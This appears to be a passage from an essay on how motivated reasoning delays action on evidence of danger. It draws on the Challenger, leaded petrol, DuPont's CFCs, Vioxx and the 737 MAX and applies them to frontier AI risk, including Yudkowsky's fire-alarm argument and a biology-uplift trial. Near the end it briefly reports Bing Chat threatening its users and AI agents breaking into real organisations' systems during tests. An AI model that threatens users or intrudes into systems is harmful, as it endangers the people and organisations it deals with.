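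Denial spreads among colleagues when it harms the others. If each person who carries on adds to the group's final loss, the truth becomes more painful to face as more colleagues deny it, because a realist has to live with knowing about damage he can't stop. The truth is easier to bear when colleagues who carry on still do the others some good, so denial then becomes less attractive as more people choose it.

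In a hypothetical team of ten, with feelings and losses measured in points, a member who denies the bad news gains 5 points of hope now but loses 8 points later through wasted effort. If he accepts the news, he suffers 1 point of dread for each colleague who denies it. The damage those colleagues do will reach him either way, so it doesn't affect his choice. When nobody else is in denial, he would gain 5 points from denial and lose 8, so he accepts the news. When four colleagues are in denial, joining them also spares him 4 points of dread, which raises his gain to 9, so he joins them. The same ten people could therefore all stay realistic or all end up deluded, depending on how they started.

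Now suppose that colleagues in denial help him by carrying on, so that each makes accepting the news 1 point more comfortable, and that denial loses him only 3 points later. If he is the first to deny the news, he gains 5 points of hope, which outweighs the later loss. Once three colleagues are in denial, accepting the news is 3 points more comfortable, so denial gains him only 2 points, less than he would lose later, and he accepts the news. Denial therefore spreads through only part of the team.

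A chief executive's mistakes affect the staff far more than theirs affect him, so both denial and realism tend to spread from the top down. The model also gives a reason why an organisation might promise to protect dissenters and then turn on them. Before any bad news arrives, everyone benefits from having a colleague who would report it. Once it has arrived and most people have explained it away, that colleague threatens the hope they depend on. The pressure to explain bad news away should be strongest on people who can't escape its consequences, perhaps including employees with much of their wealth in their employer's shares, as some at Anthropic may have.

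Everyone in the model has seen the same bad news, so unlike the people in the smoke-filled room experiment, they don't take their colleagues' calm as evidence that all is well. The model is therefore useful for explaining how well-informed people could go wrong together, but it is a theory, and hope and dread would be very hard to measure in a real boardroom.

### The night before the Challenger launch

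The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A joint in one of its booster rockets had failed. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping through each joint, but cold rubber springs back into shape slowly. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, made the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. A presidential commission led by the former secretary of state William Rogers investigated the accident and reported that June. The sociologist Diane Vaughan re-examined the records for her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*.

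Engineers had first found gas damage to an O-ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The design didn't allow for any damage. But the shuttle kept coming home, and after each case the engineers studied the damage and concluded that the risk was acceptable. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, gave the example of a ring that gas had burned to a third of the depth at which the seal would fail. Officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings weren't meant to burn at all.

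On the evening of 27 January, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA on a conference call not to launch unless the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer. The rings had been at that temperature on the coldest launch so far, which had also had the worst leak of gas past a ring. The engineers expected the rings to be below 30°F (−1°C) in the morning. NASA's managers challenged the reasoning because gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster programme at Marshall, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said that the advice appalled him but that he wouldn't launch against it.

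Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk in private. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay. A senior executive then told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed to recommend a launch, without giving the engineers a vote, and told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive.

Before a launch, a contractor normally had to show that its equipment was ready to fly. Boisjoly told the commission that this time the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". So inconclusive evidence, which would normally have stopped the launch, was enough that evening to let it go ahead.

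NASA and Thiokol had accepted the damaged O-rings at one review after another, so by 1986 flying with them was normal and the advice to stop was the new claim that needed support, though nobody had announced a new rule. Vaughan adds that NASA's engineers expected an argument with numbers, while Thiokol's engineers had mostly observations and a strong feeling that cold was dangerous. Their case looked weak by the standards that everyone in the conference shared.

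They could have made a better one from records they already had. Their charts of past damage left out the flights whose rings had come back intact. When the commission included these, it found damage on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above, but on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about one in 300. The engineers had only a few hours to prepare, and nobody made that comparison.

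Waiting a day or so for warmer weather would have been a minor setback. Mulloy was more worried about a general minimum of 53°F, which would have ruled out many winter launches. He could have accepted the delay and argued about that rule later, but the conference participants treated a small, reversible precaution as a lasting restriction.

NASA was not trying to make a profit, but it had promised far more flights than it was managing and had already postponed this one several times. By Vaughan's account, managers at Marshall dreaded being the ones to delay a launch. The commission blamed schedule pressure, among other causes. Vaughan concluded that managers had followed the safety rules, although she had expected to find that they broke them under that pressure. In her view, the schedule had shaped what people considered acceptable long before that evening. If so, investigators may never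 find a moment when somebody chose the schedule over safety.

Commercial motives played some part in the case. Thiokol was a company, and the commission concluded that its managers had changed their position "to accommodate a major customer". But the people who demanded more proof were public employees, so pressure from schedules and careers can produce the bias without shareholders. A single disaster can't show how often this happens, because engineers also raise worries before launches that go well, and few people write about those meetings.

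### From students to executives

Participants in the Dana experiment could gain one dollar by not looking, whereas an executive at an AI company may hold shares worth many millions. The bias could well be stronger at those stakes. Grossman and Hua report that people avoid information less when being fair costs them less, which suggests that an executive who would lose a lot of money by being cautious has more reason not to look. But extending this from one dollar to a fortune is a guess. A mistake could also cost the executive a fortune, and he has analysts to check the facts and lawyers who will later ask what he knew.

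*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) treats the wish to be right and the wish for a particular answer as separate motives, and a person can feel both strongly. It also describes a dispute about whether money distorts judgement by itself or only when the conclusion affects how a person sees himself. A founder who believes his company makes the world safer has both money and self-image at stake when a test indicates that its product is dangerous.

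The experiments are better evidence that this bias exists than that any particular executive has it. Hutmacher and colleagues stress that motivated reasoning is hard to distinguish from the effect of honest earlier beliefs. An executive who has seen years of reassuring results should be more sceptical of a sudden alarm than a newcomer would be. One way to separate motivated reasoning from honest belief is to look at how the company treats surprising good news. Renner's participants doubted an unexpectedly good cholesterol result if it contradicted their other result. If a company repeats tests with unexpectedly bad results but accepts unexpectedly good ones, surprise can't explain the difference.

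## What did companies in other industries do with early evidence of harm?

Experiments with students give only indirect evidence of what executives do when a lot of money is at stake. Older industries offer more direct evidence, because companies there received early warnings, said what would persuade them, and eventually acted or were forced to. Leaded petrol, the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, the painkiller Vioxx and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner all turned out to be dangerous, so they show how companies behaved when the warning was right.

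### Leaded petrol

In 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. Petrol containing it went on sale in early 1923, although people in public health and the labour movement were already worried about spreading lead so widely. Their fears grew when workers who made the concentrated compound died. The makers suspended sales in May 1925, and the US Surgeon General called a conference to discuss the danger.

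Robert Kehoe was a doctor who advised the Ethyl Corporation, which owned the patents on leaded petrol. He promised that the company would stop distributing the petrol "from that moment" if anyone could show an actual hazard, as Nriagu (1998) recounts in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*. But he added that nobody should throw away something so useful on the basis of opinion. Touart, a New York hospital doctor, proposed the opposite burden of proof. He argued that because the petrol was under suspicion, the companies should keep it off the market until somebody had conclusively shown that it wasn't poisonous.

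Nobody could have met either standard in 1925. Most of the data at the conference came from the industry or from government studies it had sponsored. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that conditions would grow worse "so gradually" that lead poisoning would creep up on the public, according to the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. In January 1926, an expert committee reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban but that the research had to continue. It warned that widespread use might prove more hazardous than anything it had studied, and that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause chronic disease.

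The Public Health Service took Kehoe's advice and left that research to the industry. Lead companies built a laboratory for him and paid all but one dollar a year of his salary, and he later called it the only source of new information on health standards for lead. His promise depended on evidence that his own sponsors were paying for. Nriagu believes Kehoe knew that his assurance was worthless. He may also have sincerely thought the exposure was harmless, but even a sincere company can keep such a promise and never act, because it doesn't look very hard for evidence of harm.

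In 1966 Kehoe told a Senate hearing that there was no evidence of a danger to public health, according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry statements against regulation. By the early 1970s, American cars released more than 270,000 tons of lead a year. Nriagu credits the geochemist Clair Patterson with the first effective challenge to Kehoe's position. The US government began reducing the permitted amount of lead in the mid-1970s, partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that new cars needed to control other pollutants. Even then, an industry spokesman wrote that the search for a factual case against lead had produced "nothing of substance". People living near traffic had by then been breathing lead for half a century, and lead damages children's developing brains.

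### DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are very stable, non-toxic gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In the early 1970s the scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that these gases would drift up into the stratosphere and break down, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. The reaction doesn't use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy large amounts of ozone. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

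DuPont made about half of America's CFCs and a quarter of the world's. In 1975 it promised to stop making them if evidence of harm emerged, while asking lawmakers to wait two or three years for more research. The wording of the promise varied. In newspaper advertisements quoted in Smith's *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy* (1998), DuPont said it was "prepared to stop production" if "reputable evidence" showed that CFCs caused a health hazard by depleting ozone. It told Congress that it "will stop production" if "credible scientific data" showed a threat to health. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) quotes a version that required a "significant" threat but also covered threats to the environment.

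DuPont did not say in any of these versions how much ozone loss would count, who would judge the evidence, or how quickly it would stop. It also did not say whether a prediction would be enough or whether somebody had to measure an actual loss. This was the most important gap, because CFCs already in the air would go on destroying ozone for decades. A company that waited for a measured loss would act only when much of the later damage was unavoidable. In 1979 DuPont was still pointing out that nobody had detected any ozone depletion, according to *Du Pont*, a case study by critics of the company.

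Around 1980, the US National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would cause a 16% loss of ozone. The Environmental Protection Agency, which had already restricted CFCs in spray cans, proposed extending its rules to other uses, and DuPont helped organise an industry alliance against the proposal. In 1982 and 1983, new Academy reports lowered the predicted loss to between 2% and 4%. A company that had closed its plants because of the higher figure would have seemed to have raised a false alarm, so DuPont had a fair argument for continuing to sell CFCs.

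DuPont's next decision is harder to defend. By Smith's account, the company had been spending $3m to $4m a year on developing substitutes, but it spent nothing in the early 1980s. Continuing the research would have been a cheap precaution, letting DuPont respond faster if the estimates rose again.

In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring. Models had not predicted a loss so large or so fast, and scientists disagreed about the cause. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began a review and concluded that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested. Senior managers accepted their conclusion. That September DuPont announced its support for an international limit on production, but it kept making CFCs and said that current emissions posed no imminent hazard.

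Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC production, in September 1987. Soon after, measurements from research aircraft linked the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine. On 22 February 1988, three US senators challenged DuPont to keep its promise. The company's chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. On 24 March, he told the senators that DuPont would phase out CFCs completely.

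During those 20 days, a scientific panel assembled by NASA published findings that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. These were measured losses over places where most people live, and they were larger than scientists had expected. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry, so DuPont presumably knew that a major assessment was coming when Heckert sent his refusal.

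DuPont maintains that it kept its word. Heckert later said the company had acted on evidence rather than speculation and hadn't hesitated once hard evidence appeared. That defence is strong if the pledge required a measured loss of ozone, because DuPont decided within a week. But the company had chosen that interpretation itself, and it meant that the theory, the predictions, the Antarctic hole and its own scientists' calculations were not enough.

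DuPont also announced a goal without a date, and it was still making CFCs in 1995. In January 1990 it told Congress that ending production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project. By October 1991, after the United Nations reported faster ozone loss, DuPont had adopted 1996 as its own target (*Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out*, Los Angeles Times, 1991). Its reason for continuing, that existing refrigerators and air conditioners still needed CFCs, was serious, but it applied just as much in 1975, when the company had promised simply to stop making them.

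The UN's environment programme estimated that controls on CFCs since 1987 would prevent 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts, according to a presentation by the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013). Those figures don't measure the harm caused by the years of waiting, which is much harder to determine. In 1985 alone, the world's factories made about a million tonnes of CFCs.

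### Did substitutes decide the timing?

When DuPont decided in 1988 to give up CFCs, company officials said that alternatives for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont had also known of several candidates since the late 1970s, although they were too toxic or too expensive. These dates don't quite fit the popular explanation that DuPont gave up CFCs once it had something else to sell.

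Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the lack of a market for CFC substitutes was a bigger problem for DuPont than the lack of substitutes. The new chemicals would sell for five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, so nobody would buy them while CFCs were freely available. An international limit on CFCs would create a market for the substitutes. These would also be harder to make, so DuPont would face fewer competitors and could expect higher profits than it made on CFCs, which had earned little since American companies stopped using them in spray cans and left the industry with too many factories.

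The company's spending supports this account. Smith found that DuPont's spending on substitute research, as a share of sales, stayed below half the company's usual research rate until 1988. It reached the usual rate only after governments had signed the treaty. The substitutes helped to bring about regulation, but the promise of regulation therefore also helped to produce them.

In the threshold formula, the treaty lowered DuPont's cost of acting because it would also bind competitors and make CFC substitutes profitable to sell. This is a good explanation of why DuPont supported limits in 1986, when scientists were still arguing about the cause of the Antarctic hole. European producers had the same science but could still sell CFCs for spray cans, and they accepted only a limit that left room for growth.

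DuPont's prospects of selling substitutes were much the same on 4 and 24 March 1988, so they don't explain what changed between those dates. The panel's report was new. It may have persuaded DuPont's managers directly or convinced them that stricter rules were now inevitable, and Maxwell and Briscoe think the company understood both. Dwight Bedsole of DuPont testified that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. Even if that is true, money may still have mattered, because the company had worked out the commercial case two years earlier.

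The profit motive doesn't fully explain DuPont's decision, though. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its sales, so it could have afforded to stop much sooner. Some of the expected profits also never came, because electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning and Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs. It seems most reasonable to conclude that the prospect of a market for substitutes made DuPont willing to give up CFCs, and the measured ozone losses determined when it announced the decision.

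### Vioxx

The drug company Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In 2000 a large trial called VIGOR compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen, and found that Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems. But 0.4% of patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Still feeling the Vioxx pain*. Merck's researchers concluded that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, and that the result therefore didn't show that Vioxx had harmed them.

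For naproxen to explain the whole difference in heart attacks, it would have had to prevent three out of every four, far more than aspirin does. Chance might have exaggerated the difference, because few patients had heart attacks. Testing Merck's explanation required comparing Vioxx with a placebo, a dummy pill that can't protect anyone's heart. In effect, accepting that explanation meant that only such a comparison could prove Vioxx dangerous.

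The early placebo trials of Vioxx were too small to show whether it raised the risk of heart attacks. After Vioxx was withdrawn, Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004) combined its trials in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* and found that patients taking it had 2.24 times the risk of a heart attack. In the trials that used a placebo, the ratio was only 1.04, but AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals* gives a range of uncertainty from 0.34 to 3.12. Those trials didn't show a danger, but they couldn't rule out a tripling of the risk. Other researchers later pooled all the placebo trials and found that the data collected by June 2001 showed a 35% higher risk of death or of events such as heart attacks and strokes, which was borderline statistically significant.

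Outsiders had doubted Merck's explanation much earlier. The published VIGOR results left out some of the heart attacks, according to *Timeline* (2007), a history of the drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put the full data online in February 2001, and in August three cardiologists published a new analysis that cast serious doubt on the naproxen theory. Regulators strengthened the label's warnings but left Vioxx on sale.

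The proof Merck had asked for came from a trial testing whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel. Patients who took Vioxx for more than 18 months had significantly more heart attacks and strokes than those who took a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after the outside experts monitoring the trial recommended stopping the trial, NEJM Journal Watch reported. Merck acted promptly once it had this proof, but in four years it hadn't completed a trial whose main purpose was to measure the risk to the heart.

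In a 2005 article in *The Lancet*, the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had led to 88,000 to 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate covers the drug's whole time on the market, including the period before VIGOR.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused a new control system, MCAS, to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. On 7 November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a directive about the procedure for pilots to follow if the nose dropped on its own. The directive didn't mention MCAS, according to Aerospace America (2019). Boeing maintained that pilots who followed the procedure could fly the plane safely while the company rewrote the software.

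The FAA completed a risk analysis on 3 December and estimated that, without a fix, the flaw would cause at least 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of a fleet of 4,800 planes, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). The FAA left the planes in service. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the plane three days later, after many other countries had done so and satellite data had shown similarities between the two flights.

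A regulator that trusted the estimate of 15 crashes might reasonably have accepted the risk for a few months while Boeing prepared a fix, because those crashes would have been spread over decades. If each plane flew for 30 years, the estimate meant one crash for every 9,600 years of flying by a single plane. With about 350 planes in service that winter, the chance of another crash between 3 December and 10 March would have been about 1%.

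The estimate depended heavily on how pilots would react. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the FAA had assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within 10 seconds, despite all the alarms. If 10 crews in 100 failed, the same calculation would give 150 crashes over the fleet's lifetime and about a 9% chance of a crash that winter. There was already reason to doubt this assumption. The House Transportation Committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic.

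In 2022 a National Academies review recommended broad improvements to how the FAA analyses risk. Nadia Milleron, whose daughter died in the second 737 MAX crash, said the agency had refused to discuss the data behind its risk estimate for the plane with the reviewers, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 Max risk assessment*. The FAA said it welcomed outside scrutiny. Since the FAA doesn't profit from selling planes, profit alone can't explain why the 737 MAX kept flying.

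The delays in these four cases varied widely. The removal of leaded petrol began about 50 years after the first warnings, DuPont's announcement on CFCs came 14 years after the theory, Merck withdrew Vioxx four years after VIGOR, and the 737 MAX was grounded four and a half months after its first crash. This fits Shapira and Zingales's argument, based on DuPont's C8 pollution, that reputation deters companies poorly when harm is slow and spread out. A crash kills people immediately, and everyone knows who built the plane. But four cases can't prove the pattern, and regulators and courts became much stronger between 1925 and 2018, which could also explain the shorter delays.

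### When a company acted fast

In the 1982 Tylenol poisonings, a profit-making company, Johnson & Johnson, needed less evidence of danger than public officials did to support a national recall. Seven people in the Chicago area died that autumn after taking capsules of the painkiller that somebody had filled with cyanide. The company recalled the affected lot and, within about a week, 31 million bottles across the country. The heads of the FBI and the FDA thought the national recall was an over-reaction, according to the news outlet SHINE. Fortune's *The fight to save Tylenol* (1982) reports that the chief executive, James Burke, had already been urging a national recall, but officials agreed to it only after an apparent copycat poisoning in California.

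Acting fast was also in the company's commercial interest. The deaths were sudden and people linked them to its brand, so Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from 35% to 7%, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Tylenol and the Legacy of J&J's James Burke*. The recall cost $100m, or about three months of the brand's earlier sales, and many of the recalled bottles might not have sold anyway. Nothing was wrong with the medicine itself, so the company could bring it back two months later in tamper-resistant packaging. DuPont and Merck couldn't do the same because the danger came from their products themselves.

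Johnson & Johnson could also recall the bottles without admitting fault, because a criminal had poisoned them after they reached the shops. In Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022), Alan Hilburg, who advised the company, said it expected people to judge it by its response and not by the cause of the problem. Sales recovered strongly within a year. But the company kept selling capsules, which are easier to poison than solid tablets. It stopped selling its non-prescription medicines as capsules only after a woman in New York died in 1986 after taking two poisoned Tylenol capsules.

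The CFC dispute offers a better example of early action on uncertain evidence. In 1975, a year after Molina and Rowland published their theory, Johnson Wax (no connection to Johnson & Johnson) announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. This was three years before the US ban and a decade before anyone found the Antarctic ozone hole. Johnson Wax bought CFCs instead of making them and could use other propellants, so acting cost it far less than it would have cost DuPont, which faced the same uncertain theory but acted later. Customers were also turning against CFC sprays.

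### Counting the false alarms

It is hard to judge from famous disasters whether waiting is usually a mistake, because few people write about companies that withdrew a harmless product. Suppose companies receive 100 warnings and only 10 are correct. If ignoring a correct warning costs society $1bn and acting on a false one costs $50m, ignoring all the warnings costs $10bn and acting on all of them wastes $4.5bn. If acting on a false warning costs $200m instead, acting on all of them wastes $18bn, so ignoring them would be cheaper. A historian who studied only the 10 disasters couldn't tell which of these cases was true.

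In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner (2013) tried to correct this imbalance for the European Environment Agency. They collected 88 claims, mostly from critics of regulation, that a government had acted against a danger that wasn't real, and checked each one against scientific reviews. The claims divide as follows.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
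|---|---|---|
| The evidence is still unclear | 32 | Mobile phones |
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Regulators took no action | 11 | The scare about the MMR vaccine |
| Critics considered only part of the danger | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one danger could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The most serious of the four false alarms began when a new strain of swine flu infected 12 soldiers in New Jersey and one of them died. The US government feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and set out to vaccinate the whole population. It vaccinated 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. The vaccine appeared to raise the risk of a rare nerve disease, and by mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer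 sign of an epidemic, but others thought it would then take too long to distribute.

The remaining false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, the slow approval of irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned on a large scale. Hansen and Tickner point out that a false alarm isn't necessarily a bad decision. Nobody could have known in 1977 that saccharin caused cancer in rats through a process that doesn't seem to matter in humans, and a label was a fairly mild response.

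Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed alarms, but their count doesn't establish this. They drew their cases from published complaints, not from a complete list of precautions, and they didn't count missed alarms in the same way. The result also depends heavily on the unclear cases. They counted a case as a false alarm only if they had at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected danger didn't exist. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that a precaution was needless, the reverse of Kehoe's rule. They counted 28 real dangers and four false alarms. If every unclear case eventually proved harmless, false alarms would outnumber real dangers by 36 to 28.

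Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner published the original version of the study as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). The risk analyst Tony Cox challenged it, and Hansen and colleagues published a reply the same year. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could check it. The review is still useful evidence against the claim that precaution usually proves needless, because nearly a third of the supposed false alarms were real dangers, even though the cases came largely from critics of regulation.

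The review is less informative about companies because it counts only government action. One of the 11 cases without any such action is Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Its maker withdrew it in 1983 because of lawsuits claiming that it caused birth defects, although large studies had found no good evidence that it did. Pregnant women in the United States then had no approved drug for the condition until 2013, when the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again.

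## Will an unmistakable sign of AI danger arrive in time?

Something close to decisive evidence of danger eventually emerged for CFCs, Vioxx and the 737 MAX, but by then people had died or much of the later damage was unavoidable. A frontier AI developer that waits for proof is counting on similar evidence to emerge early enough to act on.

### The smoke-filled room

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that there would be no unmistakable sign that AGI was near. He was writing about people who planned to put off working on AGI's dangers until it was clearly near. He thought the evidence would stay open to dispute until somebody had built AGI, so people would never be able to act on the danger without fear of looking foolish.

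He drew on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Participants filled in a questionnaire while the experimenters filled the room with white smoke, according to a psychology textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did so when they sat with two actors who ignored it, according to *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, a study from Brown University. When three real participants sat together, somebody reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups, according to the CNM textbook. If each of the three had been as likely to report it as a person alone, somebody would have done so in about 98% of groups.

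FORRT's *Bystander Effect* describes Latané and Darley's two explanations for the effect. People in a group may assume that somebody else will act, and the others' passivity may make them unsure whether to act at all. Yudkowsky emphasizes embarrassment. People don't want to look panicky, so they try to appear calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm solves this problem, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door. Everyone hears the alarm and knows that the others have heard it, so leaving isn't embarrassing.

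Yudkowsky expected AI to produce many warning signs but no unmistakable one, because people could always explain an achievement away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could conclude that AI had advanced, or only that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. He added that experts misjudge how near a breakthrough is, even when they are about to make it themselves. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years away, but he and his brother achieved it two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he produced one.

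He also suggested a way for people to check their own motives. Someone who finds a 50% chance of danger too uncertain to act on can imagine that everybody else also puts the chance at 50% and agrees on the right precaution. If acting then feels easy, uncertainty about the danger wasn't the real obstacle. A manager could try the same exercise with a worrying test result.

The psychology behind the argument is fairly solid. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) reviewed research from the 1960s to 2010 and reported that many studies had found people less likely to help when others were present. But the presence of others did not reduce helping in certain dangerous emergencies, which would fit Yudkowsky's account if people find such emergencies easier to recognise.

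His confidence in alarms looks less justified. In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior*, the Brown researchers tested 150 people one at a time, setting off a fire alarm while each did an unrelated task. Half were in a real room and half in a virtual copy. Of the 50 who had no companion, 26 left. When a companion walked out, 38 of 50 left, but when the companion ignored the alarm, only nine of 50 did. Participants knew they were in a laboratory, which may have made them less worried. If companies influence one another in a similar way, one developer that visibly takes precautions could make it easier for others to follow.

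Some of what Yudkowsky predicted has happened. AI systems now answer PhD-level science questions as well as specialists do, yet experts still disagree about whether people could lose control of AI. Bengio and colleagues report that some consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities.

But his argument applies better to the arrival of AGI than to a company's decision about one product. A developer can test a model it has already trained, whereas nobody could test the Wrights' aeroplane in 1901. Companies can also act without an alarm, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also released models with additional protections in 2025, although neither company could prove or rule out a danger. The lack of an alarm matters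 more when a company needs others to act too. Anthropic says its doubts about the test results left it with a weak case for action across the industry.

### Could smaller accidents give the warning?

The best reply to Yudkowsky is that nobody needs an alarm if the danger grows gradually. Weak systems would cause small accidents, and people would learn from them and put protections in place before stronger systems could cause a disaster.

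AI has already had some accidents of this kind. Microsoft's Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant announced in February 2023, sometimes produced threats against its users but couldn't directly harm them. In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests, which was more serious but still far from a catastrophe.

Such accidents give more warning when they are much more common than disasters. Suppose that a type of AI system causes 100 small accidents for every disaster, in random order. The chance that at least ten small accidents come before the first disaster is about 91%. If there are only two small accidents for every disaster, the chance falls to about 2%. The calculation assumes that the systems stay the same. A new model might cause a disaster on its first day in use, and years of minor accidents with weaker models would reveal little about that danger.

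People also have to hear about the accidents. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, complain that Microsoft patched Bing Chat's problems but never published a report on them. Other researchers therefore couldn't learn which technical and management decisions had led to the chatbot's threats. Even a well-known accident can mislead people if it ends harmlessly, as early O-ring damage misled NASA.

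### Lead time and response time

A warning helps only if it comes early enough for people to respond before the harm occurs. Whether it does depends partly on how fast AI improves.

Suppose a developer's quick tests can no longer show that its model is harmless, and that a model able to complete tasks eight times as long would be dangerous. Task length would have to double three times to reach that point, so the lead time is 12 months if it doubles every four months and 21 months if it doubles every seven. Before acting, the company wants a laboratory trial that takes eight months. It then needs one month to decide and four months to install protections, so its response time is 13 months. The protections would be a month late at the faster rate of improvement and eight months early at the slower one.

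If the company decides on the protections as soon as the quick tests stop being reassuring, its response time falls to five months. It can still run the trial, but it no longer has to wait for the result, so it will be in time at either speed.

According to Bengio and colleagues, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete has doubled every seven months on average since 2019. But Bengio, Clare and Prunkl cite a study in which it rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025, doubling roughly every four months. Both rates come from measurements of real AI systems, mostly on software tasks.

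### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

The largest trial of this kind took about eight months from its start to publication. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

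The trial ran for eight weeks from 26 June 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no scientific instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

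Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference chance could easily explain. The models often gave wrong answers about which genetic sequences and materials to use, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Other results suggested a modest benefit. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, and estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

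The main result does not prove safety. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few people did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

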